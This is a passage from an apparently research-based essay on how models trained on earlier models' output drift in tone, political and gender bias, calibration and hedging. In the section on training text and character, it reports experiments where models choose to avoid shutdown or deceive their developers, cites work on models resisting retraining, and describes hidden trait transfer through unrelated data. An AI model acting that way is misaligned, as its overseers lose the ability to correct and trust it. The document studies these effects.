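Dolezal and colleagues leave open whether the damage from retraining persists when many different models write the web. The two-outcome model gives a partial answer for tone. Suppose two developers each produce half of the AI text. One tunes with *k* = 4.6, and the other does not push tone, so its *k* is 1. At λ = 0.24, the upbeat share of their shared corpus settles at 0.40. The second developer's models then write upbeat pages 40% of the time instead of 34%, because they learn partly from the first developer's text.

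*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyses two models that train on each other's output while each serves its own users. Increasing the amount of human-selected text for one model can make it match its users' preferences less well in the long run, because the extra selection also changes the other model, whose output then affects the first model's training data. With enough real data in both corpora, the pair still settles at a single point.

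This reversal can't occur in the simple two-outcome model, where a stronger push by either developer always makes the shared corpus more upbeat. It requires models to depend on each other in more complex ways, such as when one writes captions for images and another generates images from captions. Still, the reversal shows that rewarding plain writing in one product may not make that product plainer in the long run.

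*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, October 2026) extends the analysis to networks of many models. Each model has an amplification factor, which measures how strongly it responds to a disturbance in its training data, and each link has a weight, which measures how much synthetic text one model takes from another. If disturbances shrink on average as they pass around the network, the system returns to its resting point. A group of models that train heavily on one another can make a return to the resting point less likely, even if each model would be stable alone. The proof assumes that a resting point exists and that the system starts near it.

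The paper also finds that sharing synthetic data makes models more alike, even when their human data differ. The researchers tested this on artificial data and small images, without measuring tone. If language models behave the same way, having many developers would not guarantee a variety of tones online, and each developer's choices would affect the tone of its competitors' models.

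## Training experiments: what successors absorb from earlier models' text

The two-outcome model assumes that a successor trained on more cheerful text will write more cheerfully. No published experiment appears to have tested this by retraining a language model over several generations and measuring sentiment as the main outcome. Researchers have run similar multi-generation experiments but measured political slant, gender bias or confidence instead. Others have changed part of a single model's training text and measured the model's character, in some cases before and after tuning.

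### Political slant over many generations

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 US political news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote a replacement for every article, the next model trained only on the replacements, and the process continued for ten rounds. A classifier labelled 53.7% of the first model's articles as right-leaning. That share peaked at 67.6% in the sixth round and then levelled off.

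Part of the slant came from GPT-2's original training. Before fine-tuning, 46.8% of its articles leaned right, 47.9% were centrist and about 5% leaned left. Fine-tuning on balanced articles did not remove this lean. A model could likewise stay cheerful after further training on text with a normal tone.

The drift was probably faster because the models always chose the most likely next word. If a model gives "illegal immigrants" a 60% chance and "undocumented immigrants" a 40% chance, it will write the first phrase every time, and the second will never appear in the next model's training data. In one article, about Donald Trump's immigration policy, the first model changed "undocumented" to "illegal", and later models kept the change. Chatbots usually choose words with some randomness, so a similar drift on the web should be slower.

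The generated articles were also badly written. The first model already repeated whole sentences several times, and by the tenth round the text was largely incoherent. The classifier was trained on real journalism, so its labels for such text are less trustworthy.

Retaining human text helped. The final right-leaning share was 41.9% when 10% of the human articles stayed in each round, and 42.7% when all earlier text accumulated. In a second experiment, all the human articles came from centrist outlets. Keeping 10% of them stopped the writing from degrading, but the centrist share of the output still rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. Wang and colleagues call this bias amplification, but the models were moving towards their human data and had not gone beyond it. The effect on tone also depends on which human text a developer keeps, since old company blogs, for example, would pull a successor towards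 cheerfulness.

Wang and colleagues also argue that growing bias and model collapse have different causes. Among 9,216 neurons, they found 3,243 whose changes tracked political slant, 1,033 whose changes tracked text quality, and 389 that tracked both. That overlap is close to the 364 or so expected by chance if the two sets were unrelated, so it is consistent with separate causes. The evidence is weak, though, because at the 5% significance threshold they used, about 460 neurons would pass each test by chance, which is nearly half the size of the quality set.

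Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, found that political slant mostly faded. In each of 20 generations, they fine-tuned a fresh base model of 1–2 billion parameters on 4,000 texts from a growing pool, then added its output and some new human text to the pool. The political experiment used tweets by US senators in five mixtures, from entirely right-wing to entirely left-wing. Over the generations, neutral tweets replaced extreme ones from both sides.

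On average, strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing collections became more moderate, but mildly left-wing ones moved further left, and mildly right-wing ones crossed over to the left. A single resting point slightly left of centre, like those in the rewriting chains, would explain this pattern. If sentiment behaves the same way and has a mildly positive resting point, a mildly cheerful corpus would become more cheerful, a slightly gloomy one would turn cheerful, and a very enthusiastic one would become calmer. A study that started from only one corpus could therefore report amplification, reversal or flattening, depending on the corpus.

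### Which text resists the drift?

Kovač and colleagues also ran 1,600 chains on 800 groups of tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs to find out which kinds of human text lead to the largest losses of quality and variety. Losses were larger for text with more varied wording and smaller for higher-quality text. They used VADER to measure how positive each group was at the start. Across all the chains, more positive text lost slightly less quality, but the effect was about an eighteenth as large as that of text length, and its direction varied between datasets.

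The study of 1,600 chains treated positivity only as a possible cause of drift and did not report how positive the generated text became. Scoring that text with the same tool would have made the study by far the largest test of how tone changes under retraining.

In one of the tweet collections, the share of AI text clearly affected quality and variety. Both hardly changed when models wrote a sixteenth of the text added in each generation. The losses grew at an eighth and a quarter, then levelled off from about a half. An estimated 24% of web pages contain AI text, which is within the range where the losses were still growing.

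In another 200 chains, each model trained on a mixture of tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs, and then wrote all three. Only three of the 21 statistically significant relationships linked the properties of one kind of text to losses in another. This supports the possibility that a successor could learn that company blogs are cheerful without becoming more cheerful elsewhere. But the instructions named the kind of text to write, which made it easier to keep the styles apart. Users don't always do this, for example when they ask for "a few words about the closure".

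### Gender bias, and the control that a tone experiment needs

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, compared three ways of training a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 short biographies from 28 professions. The first trained the model repeatedly on the human biographies. The second had each round's model write new biographies, then continued training it on them. The third also used biographies written by each round's model, but restarted training from the original model each time so that changes to the model itself did not build up.

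The models wrote biographies either by continuing the first 30 tokens of a real one or by imitating three real examples. After each round, the model chose a person's profession from two options. The bias score is based on the difference between its success rates for men and for women in the same profession, so a higher score means more bias. After training on human biographies alone, the model had a bias score of 13.2 and got 42.1% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which guessing gives 25%.

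| Training | Source of biographies | Bias after round 1 | Highest bias | Bias after round 5 | MMLU after round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued | Openings of real ones | 15.8 | 20.4 | 19.4 | 32.1% |
| Continued | Three examples | 16.4 | 18.8 | 13.5 | 24.6% |
| Restarted | Openings of real ones | 17.5 | 18.3 | 17.9 | 39.1% |
| Restarted | Three examples | 16.4 | 19.7 | 18.9 | 37.3% |

Bias rose in the first round in all four settings, while MMLU scores barely moved. This supports Proskurina and colleagues' conclusion that bias can grow before the usual signs of collapse appear, but later rounds are less clear. In the second row, bias returned almost to its starting level while general knowledge scores fell to the level of guessing. The model may have treated men and women more equally only because it could no longer tell a nurse from a physician.

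They also cite falling perplexity as a sign that the models were healthy, but they measured it on each round's own training text. The score may have fallen only because the models' text was becoming more predictable. A tone experiment should therefore test every generation on the same prompts.

Training on human biographies had itself raised the bias score from 10.3 to 13.2, and more rounds of human text might have raised it further. Comparing round five with round zero can therefore make AI text appear responsible for a change that any extra training would cause. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, avoided this problem with a matched control. They trained one line of models on its own output for five generations and a second line on fresh human text, with the same starting model, amount of text and number of training steps. At each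 generation, they attributed only the difference between the two lines to the AI text.

For sentiment, the effect of AI text at generation *t* would be

*S*(AI line, *t*) − *S*(human line, *t*),

where *S* is the average score on the same prompts. Suppose a model starts at 0.20 and reaches 0.35 after five generations of its own text. If its twin reaches 0.28 because the human pages come mostly from shops, AI text explains a rise of only 0.07, less than half of the apparent 0.15.

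By the fifth generation, perplexity on unseen human text was 2.13 times the control's for a model with 160 million parameters and 1.46 times for one with 2 billion. The study mainly examined sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into often interpretable features. An autoencoder built for the first generation fitted later ones less and less well. Retraining it mostly restored the fit, but in the smaller model, information once concentrated in a few features remained spread over more. A cheerfulness detector built from the first model's features might therefore become unreliable, so researchers should also score the text.

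### Why would a model drift on its own text?

If a model trains on a faithful sample of its own writing, it has no reason to change on average. Training adjusts a model to make the sampled text more probable. When each text *y* appears as often as its probability *p*(*y*) implies, the average adjustment is

Σ *p*(*y*) ∇log *p*(*y*) = ∇ Σ *p*(*y*) = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to one. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, used this argument to look for the causes of drift. They had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions, fine-tuned it on its own answers, and repeated this for five rounds. Its accuracy on a separate test barely changed (57.3% to 56.7%), but it became more confident, and the variety of its word choices, measured as entropy, fell by 60% over four rounds.

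Two ordinary design choices caused the narrowing. The model trained twice on each answer, which had the larger effect, and it generated text with a setting called top-p, which keeps only the most likely words that together make up 95% of the probability. If the model would open 96% of closure notices with a warm word, top-p raises this to 100%, and the next model's training data contains no plain openings. When Sumit and colleagues removed both, entropy stayed almost constant (0.292 at the start and 0.296 four rounds later), although they ran this version only once.

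A model's tone should not become more cheerful when it trains on its own text, unless tuning, users' choices or the sampling method pushes it that way.

Style can also change in ways that would make sentiment scores misleading. In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language – It Restructures It* (2026), hedging words became 44% more common over eleven generations and linking words such as "however" more than doubled, while question marks fell by 92%. Exclamation marks, which VADER treats as a sign of stronger feeling, did not rise steadily as the other surface features did. The model studied by Sumit and colleagues, by contrast, became more confident. The two studies tested different tasks, but they suggest that a successor could sound more cautious while giving more extreme probabilities.

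### Training text and a model's character

The clearest evidence that a corpus can shape a model's character comes from Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and varied only what the text contained about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on a version with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary web text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

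They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions. The bad action served the AI's own interests, for example by avoiding shutdown or deceiving its developers. One set of questions came from articles and another from textbooks. The invented documents covered situations like those in the article questions, but not those in the textbook questions.

| Training text | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
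|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

All four models then received the same tuning, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. The model given good examples kept its advantage. On the article questions, with an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. Tuning removed the harm from the bad examples when the model had read them throughout its training, and that model then behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for tuning to target. However, in some versions where they added the bad examples only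 late in training, the increase in bad choices remained after tuning.

The documents described how an AI behaves and why, and the test was about how an AI would behave. That is a much more direct lesson than a model would get from a cheerful hotel page, which doesn't mention AI. The closest equivalent on the web may be the many pages that quote chatbots' replies. If those replies are upbeat, a successor could learn that an AI assistant is supposed to sound that way, even if such pages are only a small part of its corpus.

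Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, studied a less direct influence. They continued training four existing chat models on posts from Twitter, now X. The "junk" posts were short and very popular, while the control posts were long and had received no likes, replies or reposts. Each model then had a little instruction tuning, on 5,000 examples, before taking tests of reasoning, safety and personality. The personality test is a multiple-choice questionnaire based on those that psychologists give to people. These are the scores of one model, Llama 3 8B, out of 100:

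| Trait | Before | After control posts | After junk posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 64.3 |
| Extraversion | 26.4 | 44.3 | 54.1 |

Psychopathy rose half as much after training on the control posts as it did after training on junk, so a comparison with the original model alone would have doubled the apparent effect of junk. The scores were also erratic. Psychopathy was 29.4 when junk made up half of the mixture, lower than when there was none. When GPT-4o-mini selected the junk by its content instead, agreeableness was higher after junk than after the control posts (82.0 against 70.6). The results suggest that the kind of post can change a model's answers about its personality, but they don't establish a consistent link.

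More instruction tuning and further training on clean text only partly restored the weakened abilities, such as reasoning. This result does not show whether the personality scores would have recovered. Xing and colleagues did not measure the sentiment of the posts, and their two groups of posts differed in both length and popularity, so the effect can't be attributed to emotional tone.

A trait can also pass between models through text that doesn't express it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. Another copy of the same model, fine-tuned on those lists, named the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before. The effect did not appear when the two models came from different base models. The fine-tuned copy received no further tuning, so the experiment doesn't show whether the preference would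 have lasted through it.

This limits how much a filter for cheerful wording could help when a developer trains a model on text from a closely related model, as companies often do when they generate tuning data with their own models. It matters less for text from the open web, because that text comes from many unrelated models and a new base model trained from scratch is not closely related to earlier ones.

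### Which feelings does a model treat as fitting?

A model's emotional norms are the feelings it treats as fitting in a given situation, for itself or for other people. They can differ from its tone. For example, a model might write a restrained notice that a business is closing but tell the owner that relief would be more fitting than grief.

The ratings Marks and Vollberg collected are among the few measurements of such norms. Eight of the nine tuned models clearly rated gains more strongly than losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated winning £6–£12 at the top of the scale, but losing the same sums only about halfway to the bottom. For sums up to £2, it rated a gain about four times as strongly as a loss. Even tiny amounts often produced near-maximal ratings, a much steeper response than people usually show.

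This lean ranged from about 1 to 24 points on a fitted measure among the tuned models, and the ninth model gave mixed results. The one base model had a lean of about 9 points, within that range, so tuning may have strengthened the lean in some models and weakened it in others. The study did not compare the same model before and after tuning, so differences in the models' training corpora could also explain the spread.

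These ratings had little influence on the models' choices. When choosing between a gamble and a sure sum, the models weighted losses about as heavily as gains, or slightly more heavily. A successor that learns from its corpus to describe setbacks mildly might still treat them as serious when making decisions.

The models answered in the first person, so the study provides little evidence of what they expect other people to feel, which matters more for a bereaved user. Meta's heart-tuned model, for example, followed a norm that other people's distress should be met with reassurance when it told a user that a bad day would pass. Nobody has tested whether a model could learn this norm from cheerful web text without such tuning.

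### Does later tuning override the corpus?

On one reading of this evidence, tuning determines a model's character and the tone of the corpus has only a minor influence. When Tice and colleagues spread documents about badly behaved AI throughout training, tuning removed the bad effect. Han and colleagues changed a chatbot's tone by adjusting a single weight in its reward. A developer who wants a less cheerful successor could make a similar adjustment, whatever the corpus contains.

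On the other reading, the corpus sets defaults that return wherever tuning provides few relevant examples. The harm from bad examples added late in training could outlast tuning. The effect of the good examples lasted through more than two million tuning conversations, although it weakened slightly in some tests. Tice and colleagues think the effect lasted because the safety examples in their tuning data dealt mostly with dangerous or toxic requests and seldom with an AI's own attempts to gain power. They also cite research in which models resist further training and revert to tendencies from their original training. Perez and colleagues' rewriting chains fit this reading too, since base and tuned models settled at similar levels of sentiment.

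The formula for ideal preference tuning suggests how to test whether tuning overrides the corpus. If tuning multiplies the odds of an upbeat answer by the same factor, *k*, in two models, the ratio between their odds stays the same. For example, when *k* is 4.6, base models that are upbeat 34% and 45% of the time become upbeat 70% and 79% of the time, and the second model's odds are about 1.6 times the first's both before and after tuning. If tuning overrides the corpus, this ratio should shrink towards 1.

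In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, before tuning, the odds of a bad choice were 8.3 times as high for models trained on ordinary web text as for models trained with good examples. After tuning, they were 5.2 times as high. Nearly four-fifths of the difference remained on a logarithmic scale, though this comparison is rough because the instructions given to the models also changed. Models trained with bad examples throughout had 1.3 times the odds of those trained on ordinary web text before tuning, but lower odds afterwards. Tuning therefore preserved most of one effect of the corpus and reversed another, so neither result holds in general.

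How much the corpus affects a model's tone probably depends on the task. Developers tune ordinary chat replies heavily and can see and correct excessive cheer in them. They have fewer examples of parish newsletters, long incident reports or letters in less common languages, so the corpus may have more influence on these. The modular effects that Kovač and colleagues found suggest that the tone of each type would depend mainly on similar documents in the corpus. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment has tested it.

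### The missing experiment

A direct test would train otherwise identical models on text that differs only in tone. Researchers could start with 500,000 human-written documents about good, bad and neutral events and have a model rewrite each one in four ways. Two versions would be plain and two upbeat, and one of each pair would leave out the bad news, such as the rent increase in the closure notice. Unless researchers vary tone and omission separately, they could mistake a successor's learned tendency to omit bad news for an effect of tone.

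All four versions would be machine-written, so differences between them couldn't come from machine style. The original documents would form a fifth group to show the effect of that style. The rewriting model should come from a different family from the models being trained, to prevent the hidden transfer that Cloud and colleagues found. People would have to check a sample of the rewrites, because a model asked for a warmer version may drop or soften a fact it was told to keep.

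The experiment need not take much compute. Tice and colleagues substantially changed their models' behaviour by adding 500 million tokens of invented documents, or about 500,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, in the last 1% of training. Their full training runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. If compute time scales with the amount of text, 45 short runs (five kinds of text, three AI shares and three repetitions) with the same supervised tuning for each would take roughly 8,000 hours. Text added late affected their base models more than text spread throughout training, so this version might overstate the effect of a cheerful web crawl. At least one comparison would need to mix the text in from the start.

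Researchers would run the same tests on every model at three stages: as a base model, after light tuning on a few thousand examples, and after full tuning that includes preference training. The second stage would show whether the tone of the corpus persists after light tuning.

To test tone, the researchers would have the models write the kinds of document found in the altered text and other kinds as well. They would report positive, neutral and negative text separately, and people who didn't know which model wrote each text would rate a sample. About 365 answers per model would usually be enough to distinguish an upbeat share of 70% from one of 79%. But two training runs on the same text can produce different models, so repeating the runs matters more than collecting a very large number of answers.

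To test forecasting, the models would estimate the probabilities of equal numbers of welcome and unwelcome events whose outcomes were not in their training text. If the upbeat text raised only the probabilities of welcome events, it would have changed more than the models' style.

The last group of tests would cover grief and failure. A user might write that a parent has died, a business has closed, or an experiment has produced nothing. The model might also have to report that it could not finish a task. Raters would record whether each reply acknowledges the loss, adds consolation the user did not ask for, or predicts improvement without any basis. The models would also rate how the person in each situation probably feels, and people who had been through something similar would give their own ratings for comparison.

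If the groups differed only as base models, tuning would have overridden the tone of the corpus. If they still differed in unusual documents after full tuning, but not in chat, the corpus would still be setting the models' default tone. To study the feedback loop, researchers would then have each model write part of the next model's corpus, and train a parallel series of models on fresh human text for comparison.

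Some of this work could begin without training new models. Tice and colleagues have released models trained on either favourable or unfavourable accounts of AI. Researchers could give these models the closure notice and the message about a parent's death, and check whether the ones trained on favourable accounts write more cheerfully.

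## Forecasting tests and audits: calibration and honest reporting of bad news

A cheerful tone can be harmless if the content is accurate. The chatbot's closure notice would mislead nobody if it read, "Thank you for eleven great years! The rent went up, so we close on Friday 12 June." The version without the rent increase omits bad news, and would still do so in dry prose. A forecast can also be too optimistic, even when the wording is sober. For example, the owner might have asked during the lease negotiations how likely a deal was, and the chatbot might have said 71% when 60% of such talks succeed.

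A sentiment score detects only tone. To find omissions, auditors have to compare the text with its source, and to judge a probability, they need a record of what happened in many similar cases.

### What an 11-point error costs

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. Suppose 40% of negotiations fail, and a model gives every one of them a 29% chance of failing. Its score is

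0.4 × (1 − 0.29)² + 0.6 × (0 − 0.29)² = 0.2521.

A model that always said 40% would score 0.24. In general, a forecaster who always says *q* about events that happen with frequency *p* scores

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even when the forecaster knows the true frequency, and the second is the amount the bias adds to the score. An error of 11 points adds only 0.11², or 0.0121, which makes the score 5% worse. Squaring also hides the direction of the error. A model that always forecast 51% would also score 0.2521, although it is too pessimistic. A test for optimism therefore needs the signed bias, which is the average forecast minus the actual frequency. For the model that forecasts 29%, this is −11 points.

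### Conversations that end badly

GPT-4 had a bias of about this size in an early test. In *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?*, Sicilia, Kim and colleagues (2024) showed models unfinished conversations from eight collections and asked how likely an outcome was. The conversations included arguments between Wikipedia editors, negotiations between campers over supplies, and appeals for charity. For negative emotional outcomes (personal attacks, unhappy negotiators and refusals to donate), forecasts were too low on average, by about 11 points for GPT-4 and about 6 points for the largest Llama-2-chat model.

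Across all outcomes, both models' forecasts were only about one point too low. This is consistent with the larger figures because the full set included both good and bad events, so underestimates of attacks and overestimates of donations would largely cancel out.

A general bias toward answering "yes" is also an unlikely explanation. In two of the four emotional tasks, "yes" meant predicting a bad event (a personal attack), and in the other two it meant predicting a good one (a donation, or a deal that pleased both sides). The bias would make the models overpredict both kinds of event, so its effects would roughly cancel in the average.

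Sicilia and colleagues suggest that preference tuning may be the cause, since the people who rate answers presumably dislike conflict. This is a conjecture because they tested no base models, and their results for smaller models were mixed. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat, which is also preference-tuned, underestimated negative outcomes by only 0.4 points, while Zephyr, a model of the same size trained on the output of larger models, underestimated them by 10.6. They think models trained this way may pick up the bias from the larger ones. If so, a favourable slant in forecasts can pass from one model to another through training text, although Zephyr's developers chose that text deliberately.

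A follow-up, *Eliciting Uncertainty in Chain-of-Thought to Mitigate Bias against Forecasting Harmful User Behaviors* (2024), also found that models were biased against predicting harmful outcomes, but called the role of tuning difficult to confirm. Both studies tested models that developers have long since replaced.

### Are newer models optimistic?

The broadest recent test appears to find optimism almost everywhere. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, gave 16 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 60 invented scenarios about matters such as exams, projects and health. They asked for the probability of success and, separately, the probability of failure, then calculated

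skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)).

Fourteen models had a positive ("optimistic") skew of 4 to 17 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had a negative ("pessimistic") one.

But the formula rearranges to P(success) + P(failure) − 100, which treats success and failure identically. It therefore shows only whether the two answers add up to more than 100, not whether the model is optimistic. A model that gave every venture a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure would have a skew of zero, while one that gave 60% for both would score +20 and count as optimistic.

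In Cho and Koshiyama's breakdown, GPT-5.4-mini gave good outcomes an average probability of 57.3% and bad ones 55.8%, for a skew of 13.1. They describe this as inflation of both probabilities, not directional optimism. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 43.4% and 48.9%. Rescaling each pair to add up to 100% puts good outcomes at 51% for GPT-5.4-mini and 47% for Sonnet. Because the scenarios are invented, there are no actual outcomes to show which model is more accurate.

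The result more likely means that most models overestimate the chance of whatever event the question names. Forecasts of real events show the same pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three older models 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. On average, Claude Sonnet overestimated the probability of "yes" by 7 percentage points, GPT-4o by 12 and Gemini 1.5 Pro by 14. This is not optimism either, because "yes" can mean a war as easily as a cure. But an owner who asks whether the restaurant will survive may get a rosier answer than one who asks whether it will fail.

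Other tests give little sign of a general favourable slant. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found models typically overconfident, especially about events they considered likely. GPT-4.1 was close to perfectly calibrated up to about 70%, but events to which it gave higher probabilities happened much less often than it predicted. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which used 1,367 resolved events, all the selected models were better calibrated than prediction-market prices. However, its measure, expected calibration error, ignores the direction of errors, so the models could still have overestimated the chances of good events and underestimated those of bad ones.

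Earnings forecasts can be used to test for optimism because higher earnings are plainly better news. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) compared models' forecasts with those of professional analysts. On average, the models' forecasts fell at the 43rd percentile of the analysts' forecasts, slightly more pessimistic than the median. They fell below the analysts' entire range 35% of the time and above it 24% of the time. The models were therefore no more optimistic than the analysts, though the analysts may have been too optimistic.

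### How models respond to good and bad news

A model can start with a fair estimate and then give too little weight to bad news. Most research cannot detect this. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points out that EvolveCast, an earlier test of how models update forecasts, retrieved news stories without controlling whether the stories were evidence for or against the event.

Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, controlled whether new evidence was good or bad and found that a small model, Qwen3-8B, reacted more strongly to bad news, the opposite of optimism. They gave the model the records of intensive-care patients and asked how likely each patient was to need a ventilator within 24 hours. They then changed the breathing measurements for better or worse by matched amounts, while keeping the model's earlier estimate the same. Strong evidence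 of worsening raised the estimated risk by 45 points, while equally strong evidence of improvement lowered it by only 26.

Part of that gap arises because an estimate of 30% can rise by 70 points but fall by only 30. Zeng and Zhang therefore divided each change by the largest change possible in that direction. After this adjustment, the model responded slightly more to improvement when the evidence was subtle, by 3% of the possible change, and more to worsening when the evidence was strong, by 16%.

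This is good evidence that the model reacted unequally, but weaker evidence that it was wrong to do so, because equal changes in a measurement don't always mean equal changes in risk. The model was also poor at the task. Given one patient who would need a ventilator and one who would not, it ranked the first as the higher risk about 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

A small test in *OptimismBench* suggests the opposite. Adding a favourable sentence to a scenario, such as a founder's ten years in the industry, raised estimates from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 13–15 points. Adding an unfavourable one, such as a founder's lack of startup experience, lowered them by 7–10 points. Cho and Koshiyama did not match the sentences for strength, so the favourable ones may have been more informative.

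These tests also have to separate the effect of bad news from the effect of contradiction. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) compared a model's changes in confidence with those of an ideal Bayesian observer, who weighs each piece of evidence correctly. Advice that opposed the model's first answer moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it about 1.1 times as far. A model that began with an upbeat forecast might therefore overreact to bad news because it contradicts the forecast. Starting half the cases with a gloomy forecast would remove this problem.

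The tone of what a model reads can also affect its forecasts. Khaybullina (2026), in *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts*, gave six small models invented earnings announcements. She made the commentary positive or negative without changing its information, and separately varied whether earnings beat expectations. In five of the six models, the tone changed the answer more than the earnings did.

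These models' accuracy on a check of numerical understanding ranged from 51% to 96%, so some may have relied on tone partly because they could not understand the figures. All of them had fewer than 8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for leading systems. Still, it suggests that a model that searches the web before answering could give a more optimistic forecast because the pages it found were upbeat, even without any retraining.

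### Reward models and hedged wording

An honest forecast often needs a hedge, such as "the talks may still fail". Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that a public reward model penalised such wording. For answers about a country's capital city, average scores were 4.03 for plain openings such as "It's", 0.82 for emphatic ones such as "I'm 100% certain it's", and −1.86 for hedged ones such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's".

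Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged wording implies that raters would choose the plain version 99.7% of the time. The preference was much weaker in the human choices behind the reward model. Hedges appeared in 4.5% of the texts that annotators chose and 5.0% of those they rejected, and in direct comparisons annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. The reward model seems to have greatly amplified a slight human preference, as with the features in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*.

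These scores don't show whether the reward model would penalise "may" in a forecast. A country's capital is a matter of record, so a good answer needs no hedge, and the model may have been right to mark one down. Zhou and colleagues separately found that the base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the versions tuned on human feedback used more emphatic phrases than hedges.

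Evidence since then has been mostly indirect. Cho and Koshiyama cite a 2025 study by Leng and colleagues that links preference tuning to overconfident answers. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists preference tuning as one possible reason models strengthen claims when they rewrite text, but cautions that earlier work, including Zhou and colleagues' study, did not examine rewriting.

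A penalty on hedging also doesn't inherently favour good news. It would reward "the deal will fail" over "the deal may fail" just as much as "the deal will succeed" over "the deal may succeed". It could make forecasts too extreme in both directions while leaving their average correct.

### Peer reviews, rewrites and summaries

Reviewers are supposed to list a paper's weaknesses, so a model writing a peer review has a professional reason to report bad news. Abdulhai and colleagues, whose essay-editing experiment is described above, also studied reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose about 9,000 papers with at least one review that a detector classed as human-written and one it classed as AI-written. Because both kinds of review cover the same papers, differences in paper quality can't explain differences between the reviews.

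The AI-written reviews gave higher scores, but the paper is inconsistent about the size of the gap. It is a full point in the abstract but 0.3 in the results section, which reports averages of 4.43 for AI-written reviews and 4.13 for human ones. The paper describes the 0.3 gap as 10%, but it is about 7%. The 0.3 figure is safer because the paper includes the averages used to calculate it.

Higher scores don't prove that the AI-written reviews were too positive, since the human reviewers may have been too harsh. A reviewer may also choose the score and use the model only to write the prose. Reviewers who use AI may already be more lenient or less attentive.

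The content of the criticism also differed. Human-written reviews were 58% more likely to list poor clarity as a weakness, while AI-written reviews were 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility and 84% more likely to comment on scalability. An author whose paper was hard to follow would be less likely to learn this from an AI-written review, even if it contained as much criticism overall.

Rewriting can also keep a warning but change how certain it sounds. Belem and colleagues asked five models to paraphrase scientific findings and radiology reports, to rewrite the findings as news, and to simplify the reports for patients. GPT-5.4-mini then judged whether each version sounded more or less certain than the original. People agree only weakly on such judgements, but the model's were closer to the human average than a typical individual's were.

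In news rewrites, the models changed the level of certainty 44–75% of the time. Human-written news versions of the same findings changed it 24% of the time, though journalists may have had more information and other goals. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Repeated paraphrasing made increases more common in the medical texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of these texts after one paraphrase and 40% after five. An explicit instruction to preserve certainty made increases about as common as decreases, but the level of certainty still changed in about 40% of the rewritten findings.

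Making a text sound more certain does not always make it more positive. In one example, a radiologist had listed chronic lung disease among the possible explanations for a feature in a scan, and the paraphrase stated it as the cause, which would give the patient worse news than the evidence supported. Belem and colleagues did not sort their texts into good and bad news, so their results cannot show a favourable slant.

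A developer might use a second model to catch such changes, but *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, November 2026), a small audit, found that these checks can fail. Kaliutau planted one change in each of 80 passages, such as replacing "roughly 1.5 percent" with "exactly 1.5 percent". Four models judged whether each passage still had the same meaning, then judged a version in which a model had reworded everything except the altered sentence.

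| Judge | Wrongly approved: altered sentence only | Wrongly approved: rest reworded too | Wrongly approved: reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

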